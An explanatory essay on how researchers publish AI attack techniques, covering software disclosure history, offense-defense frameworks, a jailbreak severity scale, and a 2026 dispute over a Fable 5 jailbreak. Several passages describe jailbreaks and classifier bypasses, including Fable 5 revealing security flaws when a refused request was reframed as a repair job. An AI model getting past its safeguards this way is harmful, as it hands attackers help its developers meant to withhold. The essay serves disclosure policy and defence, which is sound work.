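# What offensive security research teaches about publishing AI attack techniques

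## Who publishes attack techniques, and what counts as one

An attack technique is a repeatable method for making a computer system do what its owner forbids, or for using one to harm people. Security researchers look for attack techniques so that someone can defend against them, and many publish what they find. Both the engineers who repair systems and the people who want to break into them read this work. People in software security have argued over how to publish it since the early 1990s. Researchers who study attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or attacks that use AI, joined the argument later, and they have no common rule for publishing.

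A researcher who has found a working attack must choose whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. The options range from telling only the company that made the system and staying silent for months to posting the method, with code, the same evening. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) describes the choice as a loop in which the finder keeps asking what to do with the information and who else should have it, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Householder and colleagues worked at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of security flaws since 1988, and they still saw no single right answer to many of these questions.

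Most of the vocabulary comes from software. A **vulnerability** is a flaw in a particular system that someone can use to make it do what its owner forbids. An **exploit** is working code or input that uses a vulnerability, and a **proof of concept** is a minimal exploit that a researcher writes to show that the vulnerability is real. A **patch** is a change to the system that removes the vulnerability. Under **full disclosure**, the finder publishes all details immediately, without waiting for a patch. Under **coordinated disclosure**, the finder first tells the maker (usually called the vendor) privately, and publishes after a patch or an agreed period. The private period is called the **embargo**. One risk of an embargo is **rediscovery**, in which somebody else independently finds the same flaw while the vendor is still working on it.

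### Three kinds of attack technique

Some techniques attack an AI system itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists several ways to attack machine-learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data. An attacker can alter the inputs to cause errors, tamper with the model or its training data, steal either of them, or exploit an ordinary bug in the surrounding software. Data extraction, which recovers training data from a model, is a form of theft. A **jailbreak** works through the input, prompting a model in a way that gets past its **safeguards**, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help, such as refusal training or a separate classifier. A **universal jailbreak** works across a wide range of harmful requests.

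A single bad answer is not a technique. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter, which is expected to miss some messages. A report of one missed message is therefore of little use unless it sets out an easy procedure for getting past the filter. They also note that CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability by its harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice may have leaked no secret and still be running normally, so this definition does not fit jailbreaks well. Cattell and colleagues propose the broader term "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope.

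Machine-learning systems are also harder to repair. According to CSET, patches for them often fix only part of a vulnerability, and they can be expensive or make the system perform worse. A **class-level weakness** is one that a whole kind of system shares and that no single patch removes. Such weaknesses are a problem for any rule that requires the finder to wait for a patch before publishing.

Other techniques use AI to carry out an attack. They include phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), deepfakes (synthetic sound or video that imitates a real person), and automated hacking, in which a model finds and exploits vulnerabilities in other software. The AI may be working exactly as its maker intended. *Hacking Security*, by Goerzen and Coleman, recounts a 2019 security conference talk in which Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook,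 said that most of the human harm from technology comes from "abuse", which he defined as the technically correct use of a product to cause harm. With automated hacking, the researcher can still report each flaw to the vendor of the target software. But if the researcher finds a cheaper way to write convincing phishing messages, it is hard to say which vendor should get the report or what a patch would be. The researcher has to ask instead about **uplift**, meaning what an attacker can do with the technique beyond what existing tools and information already allow.

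The last kind is research on how AI manipulates people. These studies measure whether and how an AI system changes what people believe or do. Their results describe the audience as much as the model. A finding about which appeals work on which readers can help someone design a warning or a fraud, and no company can fix readers' susceptibility with a software patch.

### Four communities and their default rules

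Four communities do most of the publishing, and each has a habit that its members follow unless something argues against it.

| Community | Default rule | Reason its members give |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability researchers | Tell the vendor privately, then publish | Users can get a patch before attackers get the details, and the prospect of publication keeps the vendor working |
| Exploit publishers | Put working code in the open | Vendors dismiss a flaw until someone demonstrates it, and defenders learn from real attacks |
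| Academic offensive-AI laboratories, which build attacks on or with AI in order to study them | Publish a peer-reviewed paper, often with code | Attackers could work the method out themselves, and defenders need to study it |
| AI safety researchers | Publish the lesson and hold back what is dangerous | No good defence may exist yet, and the details could help someone do serious harm |

People move between these groups, and the same researcher may report one flaw privately and publish code for the next. Vulnerability researchers have the most settled practice. Householder and colleagues observed in 2017 that most vendors and researchers in traditional computing had reached "a reasonable rhythm" of giving the vendor some time to fix a flaw before it is published.

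Exploit publishers, some of whom maintain public collections of exploits, value the code for its own sake. In *Publishing exploit code*, part of a discussion on two security mailing lists, ChayoteMu (2005) argued from a student's point of view that a textbook can explain a type of attack, but only the exploit shows how it works on a particular program. Another participant, writing as an ordinary user, thought public disclosure was almost the only thing that got vendors to fix bugs. Both argued from personal experience, as did nearly everyone in the early debate.

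The two AI communities came into public contact in 2019 over programs that write text. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what happened. In February of that year, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but chose not to immediately release the trained weights of its larger versions (the numbers that make up the finished model). It feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. OpenAI released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from software security. This was a **partial release**, in which the publisher holds back prompts, code, data or key details. OpenAI was worried about what many AI safety researchers call an **information hazard**, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

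A team at the University of Washington instead published its paper on Grover, a model built specifically to generate fake news, together with the dataset and the code for building the model. The team gave reasons that were already familiar in security research: malicious people could easily build their own version, defenders need to know about the attack, and secrecy doesn't protect anyone for long. Two master's students at Brown University went further and replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

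The two camps differed less than their language suggests. For a period the Grover team gave its larger weights only to researchers who asked by email, and it released them to everyone several months later. The two sides differed mostly over the code and data, and over the theory behind the delay. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both had borrowed too freely from software. A software patch often takes weeks to make, fully resolves the vulnerability and spreads automatically, but society has no comparable fix for machine-written disinformation. They concluded that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in software. They based this on a comparison of the features of different fields and did not count attacks that followed publication.

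### How software security reached its rule

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a vulnerability told the vendor quietly. After CERT/CC was founded in 1988, it checked these reports, alerted the vendors and published the vulnerabilities once a fix existed. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who ran a monitoring company, explains in *Full Disclosure* (2001) that this failed because vendors had no reason to hurry when they knew nobody would publish before the fix. Some vendors threatened researchers, and many vulnerabilities went unfixed for years.

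Scott Chasin founded the Bugtraq mailing list on 5 November 1993 for people who wanted the details of security flaws. Anyone could post, and the list had no moderator until June 1995. *From subversives to CEOs*, by Goerzen and Coleman, describes how finders could therefore reach readers directly, without anyone turning their reports into vague advisories like those CERT issued. Bugtraq's readers included system administrators, academics and hackers with few legal scruples. The researcher Jonathan Brossard relaunched the list at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2026. In the announcement from Bugtraq (2026), the conference's founder, Jeff Moss, holds that "the bug belongs to the finder".

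Vendors often called reported flaws "theoretical". The motto of the Boston hacking group L0pht was "make the theoretical practical", and others shared the idea. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that exposed weak password protection in Windows NT. Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw. The next year another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, publicly defended releasing Back Orifice, a program that let even an unskilled person control someone else's Windows computer. By 2002 Bill Gates had made security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company was hiring hackers. Goerzen and Coleman credit much of the change to the hackers' long campaign to embarrass the company. That is plausible, although Microsoft had also just dealt with a year of destructive worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer.

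In the early 2000s, an "anti-security" movement of hackers opposed any publication of exploits and wanted knowledge of them to stay in the underground. A few of its members broke into the systems of researchers who published.

In 2000, CERT/CC stopped waiting for vendors to release patches before it published vulnerabilities. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), posted on Bugtraq, announced that from 9 October the centre would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. Active attacks could shorten the period, and a flaw that required a change to a standard could lengthen it. CERT/CC (2000) explained that finders who saw no responsible way to publish felt forced to go public to coerce the vendor, often with a working exploit. It also said that a large organisation would find a shorter deadline hard to meet. CERT/CC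 still refused to distribute exploits, because in its experience they helped few people and harmed many more. Its current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day period.

In the summer of 2001, the Code Red worm revived the dispute over publishing security flaws. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server that the security company eEye had found. eEye had told Microsoft in May and waited for the patch on 18 June before publishing, according to PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned*. Critics still blamed eEye for publishing too much detail, and the dispute moved from when to publish to how much to publish.

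Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, made the critics' case that October in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). He defined "information anarchy" as deliberately publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting vulnerabilities, with no regard for how others may use them. Culp reasoned that because complex software will always have flaws, how people handle them matters a great deal. Five worms had caused billions of dollars of damage in a year, and each used flaws for which someone had already published instructions. Some copied the published code, even its file names. Culp also disputed the supposed benefits of publishing exploits. He argued that administrators need the patch and can apply it without knowing how the attack works. Fixes for the flaws some worms used had been available for up to a year, yet published exploits had not scared users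 into patching. And vendors would talk less openly about flaws if doing so led to attacks. Culp still wanted researchers to publish which products a flaw affects, what damage it allows and how users can protect themselves.

Schneier replied the next month. He described the life of a vulnerability as a graph of danger against time. Danger grows as more people learn of the flaw, and rises by orders of magnitude once someone writes an automatic tool that unskilled people can run. It falls when the vendor issues a patch, but never to zero, because many owners don't install the patch. Schneier called the area under this curve the "window of exposure". Both camps wanted to shrink it, Culp by limiting what people know and Schneier by forcing vendors to release patches sooner.

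Schneier's method depended on detail, because a vendor can deny a flaw if the report is vague, or call it theoretical if the report describes it scientifically but includes no code. He also argued that demonstration code is the only way to check that a patch works. Secrecy rests on the assumption that the researcher found the flaw before any attacker did, but attackers had sometimes known of a flaw for months or years. When Culp compared publication to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, Schneier answered that there really was a fire.

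The two sides disagreed about the facts of Code Red. Elias Levy, then Bugtraq's moderator, had already pointed out in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001) that the worm was based on an earlier one that exploited a flaw with no public details. He added that Code Red attacked eEye's flaw by a different and more sophisticated method than the one eEye had described. This contradicts Culp's claim that all five worms used the published techniques, but neither essay compares the worm with the advisory, so readers cannot check from the essays who is right. Levy did accept that the announcement had triggered the worm's release. In another post, he acknowledged that detailed disclosure benefits people who keep up with security but, in the short term, hurts those who do not.

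Culp and Schneier agreed on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Schneier wanted the finder of a flaw to give the vendor a few weeks' notice before publishing, and he thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits. They still disagreed about demonstration code, and about whether the finder should publish if the vendor didn't fix the flaw in time.

A written standard proved hard to agree on. Christey and Wysopal (2002) submitted a draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, to the internet's technical standards body. eWeek's *Security Proposal in Jeopardy* reported that the draft grew out of talks at a Microsoft conference and would have had people who found vulnerabilities publish them, in most cases, only after a fix was available. Much of the criticism was about how the draft defined "responsible". Christey and Wysopal withdrew it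 because the standards body deals with technical protocols, not human conduct.

The word "responsible" caused trouble again in July 2010. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) accused vendors of using it to delay fixes indefinitely, while attackers rediscovered the same flaws. Google's security team backed deadlines for serious flaws and suggested at most 60 days for critical ones, which Google later changed to 90. The same month, Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) replaced "responsible" with "coordinated". Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, explained in the company's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that the old term was too subjective, and conceded that the new practice rested on the same premise. The new practice did add an exception that let finder and vendor publish details together before the patch if attacks had begun, because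 many independent parties can observe an attack.

Microsoft and Google now agreed that vendors should be told privately first and that details should eventually be published. Microsoft set no fixed deadline and asked the finder and the vendor to try to agree on one, while Google wanted a deadline that would hold even if the vendor missed it. Neither had measured which policy protects users better. Microsoft argued from ten years of experience that exploitation becomes much more likely once details are public, and Google said there was no particular consensus on the question.

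Governments have since written coordinated disclosure into their rules. Cattell and colleagues list requirements for US civilian agencies, for medical-device companies and, under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for software manufacturers. They think the existing process needs substantial changes to handle the range of problems in machine-learning models, because a fix may require retraining the model or redefining its purpose.

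## Judging whether a finding helps defenders or attackers more

Coordinated disclosure is a good rule if publishing the details once a patch exists helps defenders more than attackers. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe wrote a framework for judging whether that is likely. They took the term "offense-defense balance" from international relations, where it means the relative ease of attacking and defending, and applied it to pieces of knowledge.

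They considered only whether publication increases or reduces deliberate misuse. They left out other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a researcher may still have good reason to publish a finding that does badly on their test.

### Six questions to ask about a finding

The framework comes down to two questions about attackers and four about defenders.

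1. Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? They might discover it themselves or learn it from each other. The likelier this is, the less harm publication adds.
2. Can attackers absorb and apply it? They have to come across the work, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires, such as money or equipment.
3. Would defenders have known anyway? A publication can give them an idea for a solution, or just alert them to the problem. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, they don't need the alert.
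4. How many more people will work on a solution?
5. Does an effective solution exist? A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works. Sometimes it is enough to detect the attack, and sometimes the attack would overwhelm any defence.
6. How cheaply does the solution spread? The owner of a website can fix it for everyone, but millions of people would have to replace their own locks.

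The answers matter more when the possible harm is greater. They can also differ depending on whether a researcher releases the basic insight, detailed results, code, data, a trained model or an easy-to-use tool.

Research intended for defence also needs checking, because the design of a detector can show attackers how to avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that detect software vulnerabilities, which may also help attackers find vulnerabilities and exploit them.

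Publishing an attack also doesn't necessarily lead people to work on a fix. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) explains that an attack paper only has to show that one assumption about a trusted system fails. A defence paper has to show that its method withstands every attack the researchers tried, and a later attack may still defeat it. Attack papers are therefore often easier to publish, and an alarming result may lead to more attack papers before anyone fixes the problem.

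The framework has no scoring rule, so two careful people can agree on all six answers and still disagree about whether to publish. In the comments on *[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a forum post, one reader worried that such frameworks encourage box-checking instead of original thought about a new threat. Another participant replied that this framework was more a way to organise one's thoughts.

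### Which attackers gain the most

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing a finding most helps attackers who can apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. They place these attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", because the least capable attackers can't use the finding and the most capable would probably have worked it out.

The width of the zone depends on what the researcher releases. Ready-made exploit code extends it down to people with almost no skill. Code mostly helps less capable attackers because experts could rebuild it from the paper, so publishing the idea but holding back the code does little to stop the strongest attackers. Trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model. An insight that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had extends the zone to the top, since even very capable attackers would not have found it alone.

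Shevlane and Dafoe argue that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable, even if a hostile state could do the research itself, as people who defend publication sometimes say. They offer no measurements, but there is some evidence from software that attackers don't already know everything researchers publish. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets after full disclosure than after limited disclosure.

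### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers often argue that another team will soon publish the same result, or that their paper adds only a little to what is already in print. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both arguments from the decision about whether to publish, and would have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose five laboratories have the same dangerous result, and each would prefer that nobody publish it. If each assumes that another will publish, all five may do so, making the assumption self-fulfilling. The rule is meant to prevent this. But a laboratory that keeps quiet while the other four publish protects nobody, so the rule makes most sense in a field whose members can agree on a policy and keep to it.

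Ignoring what is already published is hard to justify, because uplift means what a technique adds to existing tools and information. But Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should judge a whole line of work rather than a single paper. When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, some critics objected that the model's text was too hard to direct to be useful for disinformation, but later models began to remove that limitation.

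The rule covers only publication by other researchers. If attackers are likely to discover the technique themselves, that still counts as a reason publication would do less harm.

### When secrecy works

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, had already asked when secrecy protects a system in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). He compared a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser may fall in the first time, but anyone who survives the fall or sees it happen will walk around the pit afterwards. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers strike only once, learn little from the attempt and can't share what they learn.

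Attacks on software are usually different because anyone can buy a popular program, attack it at home as often as they like and post whatever works. The vendor also can't easily keep a flaw secret while telling millions of users to install the patch. Swire made an exception for hidden surveillance, because intruders learn nothing about a camera they never notice.

In 2004 Swire turned this into a general model. Announcing it to a security mailing list, Swire (2004), in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, set two clichés side by side: there is no security through obscurity, and loose lips sink ships. Which one applies depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* lists the four resulting cases, which fit together like this:

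| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: both sides gain, so it matters who receives the information |

Swire thought advocates of open source assumed that disclosure hardly helps attackers, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people. In practice, one or more of these assumptions often fails, so secrecy is useful more often than the advocates say. In *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, Shapiro and Siegel looked at a similar trade-off for governments that hold information useful to terrorists. Shevlane and Dafoe report that Shapiro and Siegel found that the effect of disclosure depends on whether the attackers already have the information and whether the government can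 use openness to find and fix weaknesses.

The model is hard to apply because defenders rarely know what attackers know. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Adam Shostack praised Swire's paper but warned that a defender who underestimates how much attackers learn will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that this was often hard to estimate. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, rejected the comparison with physical security, asking, "Do you know if I stole your chair today?" Unlike a stolen chair, a hacked computer may go unnoticed. Researchers should therefore be unsure whether attackers already have a finding, though this doesn't refute the model.

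### Why software may be a special case

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing a finding helps defenders only if they can turn it into protection that works and spreads. Software patches usually meet both conditions, since they are quick, complete and easy to distribute. Attackers could often have found a published flaw anyway, because software flaws are in constant supply and are usually easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

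They then give cases where these conditions fail:

- In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Blaze knew of no simple and complete remedy except to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible.
- Research on how to make a dangerous virus may not lead to a vaccine. Scientists still had none for HIV when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote.
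- A drone can approach an oil facility from many directions and hit many points on it, so the owner can't just block its path. In 2020 there was no cheap and effective defence.

They argue that AI is often closer to these cases than to software. AI systems automate things that normally take human intelligence, so people can use them to interfere with relationships between humans. In 2019, for example, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to change.

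Automatic detection of AI-made speech or text would help, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that it would solve the problem. Attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. The Grover team found that fake articles which got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them. A detector for cloned voices might also require a company to monitor telephone calls, pay for a lot of computation and accept false alarms about real callers. Some of the most important defenders are large technology companies, which gain less from a publication because they are more likely than most attackers to make the discovery themselves.

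Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude from this that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software. Their argument supports the weaker claim that AI researchers can't assume openness helps defence, but it doesn't show how often openness does harm. Their main examples, text generation and voice imitation, also involve attacks on people, while much of the later research attacks AI systems, which are themselves software.

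### What has changed by 2026

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user without their installing anything. In June 2026, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to restrict its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report from Amazon. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the researchers behind the report had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write an exploit. Anthropic removed access for all users, although it disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak justified recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. About three weeks later, it began to restore access with a new classifier trained to block the reported behaviour.

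The repair is at least as fast as an ordinary software patch and spreads more easily, but it is incomplete. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding. Anthropic concedes that making any model fully robust is probably impossible.

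By contrast, anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model. The developer can publish a safer version but can't withdraw the copies people already have, so users who want the old behaviour can keep the old file. Publishing a jailbreak may help the developer build the next model, but it doesn't fix existing copies.

AI has also made software flaws easier to rediscover, which strengthens the case for openness in software security, where it was already strongest. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued on the Linux kernel mailing list in May 2026 that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools is by definition not secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another kernel maintainer, agreed after seeing a flood of duplicate reports. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, objected that although anyone could find such a bug in theory, an announcement draws the attention of many people who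 would never have looked.

The maintainers sided with Torvalds but kept some details private. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires reporters to treat a bug as public if they used AI to find it, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Reporters must not publicly share the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November update whose text says that keeping the bug itself private "would protect nobody". Under the update, the fix goes through the public process while the exploit details go privately to maintainers.

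This is a sensible response to both sides. Capable attackers can run the same tools, so hiding the bug from them achieves little. Less capable attackers would benefit most from working code, which the maintainers withhold. But Peisach's objection still applies until users install the fix, because a public fix shows attackers where to look. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to a two-week cycle for stable updates.

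So Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast between software and AI is now too coarse. It is more useful to ask whether a finding is a patchable flaw in one system, a weakness that many systems share, or an attack on people. The three findings below are invented examples, one of each kind.

### A data leak in a chatbot service

Suppose a researcher notices that a chatbot service sometimes shows customers parts of other people's conversations. The cause is an error in the code that stores the conversations.

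Attackers could well find this flaw themselves, because any customer can test the service cheaply and as often as they like. If someone published the steps, attackers could also use it with little skill. The company that runs the service may not know about the flaw, so reporting it to them is valuable. Only the company's engineers can change the code, and they have strong reasons to do so, so a public announcement would bring in few people who could help. A complete fix exists, and one change on the company's servers protects every customer.

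The usual software rule works well here. The researcher should tell the company privately and publish after the repair. By then the details are almost useless for attacking that service, but engineers elsewhere can use them to check their own code for the same error. Conversations that have already leaked stay leaked after the repair, so the company also needs to tell the affected customers.

The answers would change if the model itself were repeating private data memorised in training. The company might then have to retrain the model or settle for a filter that catches most cases. If the company had also released the weights, the copies would keep leaking the data, and the details would never become harmless.

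### A weakness shared by safeguard classifiers

In the second case, a researcher finds a general way of wording dangerous requests that the safeguard classifiers of several developers fail to recognise.

Some attackers would find individual prompts that work, since they can keep trying. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the service tells users when it has blocked a request. That is fair to someone whose harmless request was blocked, but it also lets an attacker learn from each failure, as Swire's trespassers learn where the pit is. The general principle behind the prompts is harder to discover than a single prompt, so publishing it would help attackers who are good at adapting a method but not at inventing one, while a list of working prompts would help almost anybody.

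How much harm attackers could do with a classifier bypass depends on the model behind the classifier. Anthropic judged that the bypass in the Amazon report exposed only routine defensive security work. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave out a separate classifier, so a bypass adds danger mainly where hosted models can do something harmful that open ones can't.

Developers already know that classifiers make mistakes, but they may not know about this one, and reporting it to only one developer would leave the others exposed. Publication would probably draw more researchers to the problem, though some would look for further attacks instead of a defence. No single patch can remove the underlying weakness, but each developer can partly address it by training its classifier on the new method. The update would take few resources to deploy, but it would block more harmless requests.

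A researcher who waited for a complete patch might wait forever. It makes more sense to tell all the affected developers, give them time to reduce the problem, and then publish the principle behind the attack and how often it works, without the prompts. CSET also recommends telling users of machine-learning systems about weaknesses, not just vendors, because users may have to protect themselves when a vendor can't. For instance, a hospital that knew how often its classifier fails could add a human check without needing the prompts.

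### A voice-cloning scam

Finally, suppose a researcher discovers that a particular script, read in a cloned voice, makes employees far more likely to approve a fraudulent payment.

Criminals have known since at least 2019 that they can imitate an executive's voice. They could also improve their scripts by trial and error, because they lose little when a call fails. But they may not know which script works best. The researcher has measured this, and anyone with voice-cloning software could use the result at once.

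Banks and large companies probably know about voice cloning in general, but many of the employees who answer the phone have never encountered this version of the scam. A warning is useful because an attacker can practise on hundreds of people, while each victim may be hearing it for the first time. It is less clear who would work on a solution, since banks, telephone companies, employers and the police each control part of the problem and none of them can issue a patch.

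A fairly good defence is to hang up and call the person back on a known number before paying, but it only works if employees do it every time, including when the caller sounds like an impatient boss. Every employer has to teach the habit separately, and people may start to distrust genuine calls.

The researcher can publish the warning and the advice to call back without printing the script. Employees don't need the exact words to follow that advice, but a fraudster would find them very useful. If a bank wants realistic training material, the researcher can share the script with it privately. Waiting a few months before publishing the script would not help much, because no patch is coming.

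## Reporting a jailbreak to the developer

As with an ordinary software flaw, a researcher who finds a jailbreak in a hosted model usually has good reason to tell the developer first, because only the developer can change the model or the classifiers around it. But they may disagree about whether the jailbreak is serious. The developer may also have no channel for reporting jailbreaks, or may accept reports only from people who sign a nondisclosure agreement.

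### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Jailbreaks range from those that unlock a single forbidden answer to universal ones. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, it said the industry had no agreed way to describe this difference. Developers therefore had no common standard for deciding which findings to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to step in.

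In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, through which it gives selected organisations its strongest models for defensive security work. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has four axes:

| Axis | Question | High score | Low score |
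|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools and information? | The output matches or greatly speeds up the work of experts | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same |
| Breadth | On how many different offensive tasks does the technique work? | It works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
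| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It is public, or nearly as easy to find as if it were | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. The assessor can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or because the developer cannot reduce the problem soon.

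If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops there and the finding is informational, however broad or easy the technique is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month and no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same output today would provide no gain, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

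This is a reasonable way to measure uplift, and it stops developers from spending time on bypasses that help nobody. But it also means one company's carelessness can lower everyone else's scores. If a company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers can use that model instead, so a jailbreak of a better-guarded competitor adds less and is rated less severe, even though the overall danger has increased.

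The first axis also gives most weight to whether the output helps experts, so a jailbreak that turns many novices into mediocre hackers could score low on it. But Shevlane and Dafoe argued that people who could not have found a technique themselves often gain the most from it. Ease of weaponization doesn't fully correct for the low score, because it measures the skill needed to prompt the model, not skill at hacking.

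Discoverability is the awkward axis for someone deciding whether to publish, because publication changes the score. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero, while the same jailbreak posted on social media gets the maximum score. A developer can therefore correctly give a private report a low rating that would no longer hold after publication. A researcher using the rating to decide what to publish should ask what the score would be if the technique were public.

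### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic drafted the scale after a dispute with the US government over a report from Amazon. The two sides had no such standard during the dispute. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model: Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners, and Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public. Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported that Fable 5 refused to look for security flaws in code but revealed some when they framed the request as a repair job.

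*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. Notifying the developer is the usual first step in coordinated disclosure. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

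Other accounts make this sound less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning.

On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about ten that night it had shut off both models for everyone. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came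 back on 1 July.

The government did not explain its security concern in any detail in the order, so what is known of its reasoning comes mostly from officials' posts and remarks to reporters. CyberScoop reports that officials thought foreign adversaries could get past the safeguards if American researchers could. They considered this worse than a jailbreak of another company's model because Mythos was better at hacking. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had tried to fix the problem or paused access.

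Officials also blamed Anthropic for releasing the model at all. One told Axios that the company had known a jailbreak could happen (*They screwed us*, 2026). Amodei had taken the danger seriously in at least some fields. According to The Decoder, he said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death" if it got past safeguards in areas such as biology.

The government would have had a much stronger case if someone was already using the jailbreak, because active attacks are also an accepted reason to move quickly in software security. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using it. But Nolan notes that nobody could say what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

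Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration as few, minor and already known. The company said that outside testers, government bodies and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. It had said openly at launch to expect narrow jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process with clear rules.

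Anthropic later tested whether other models could do the same. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit that Fable 5 had written.

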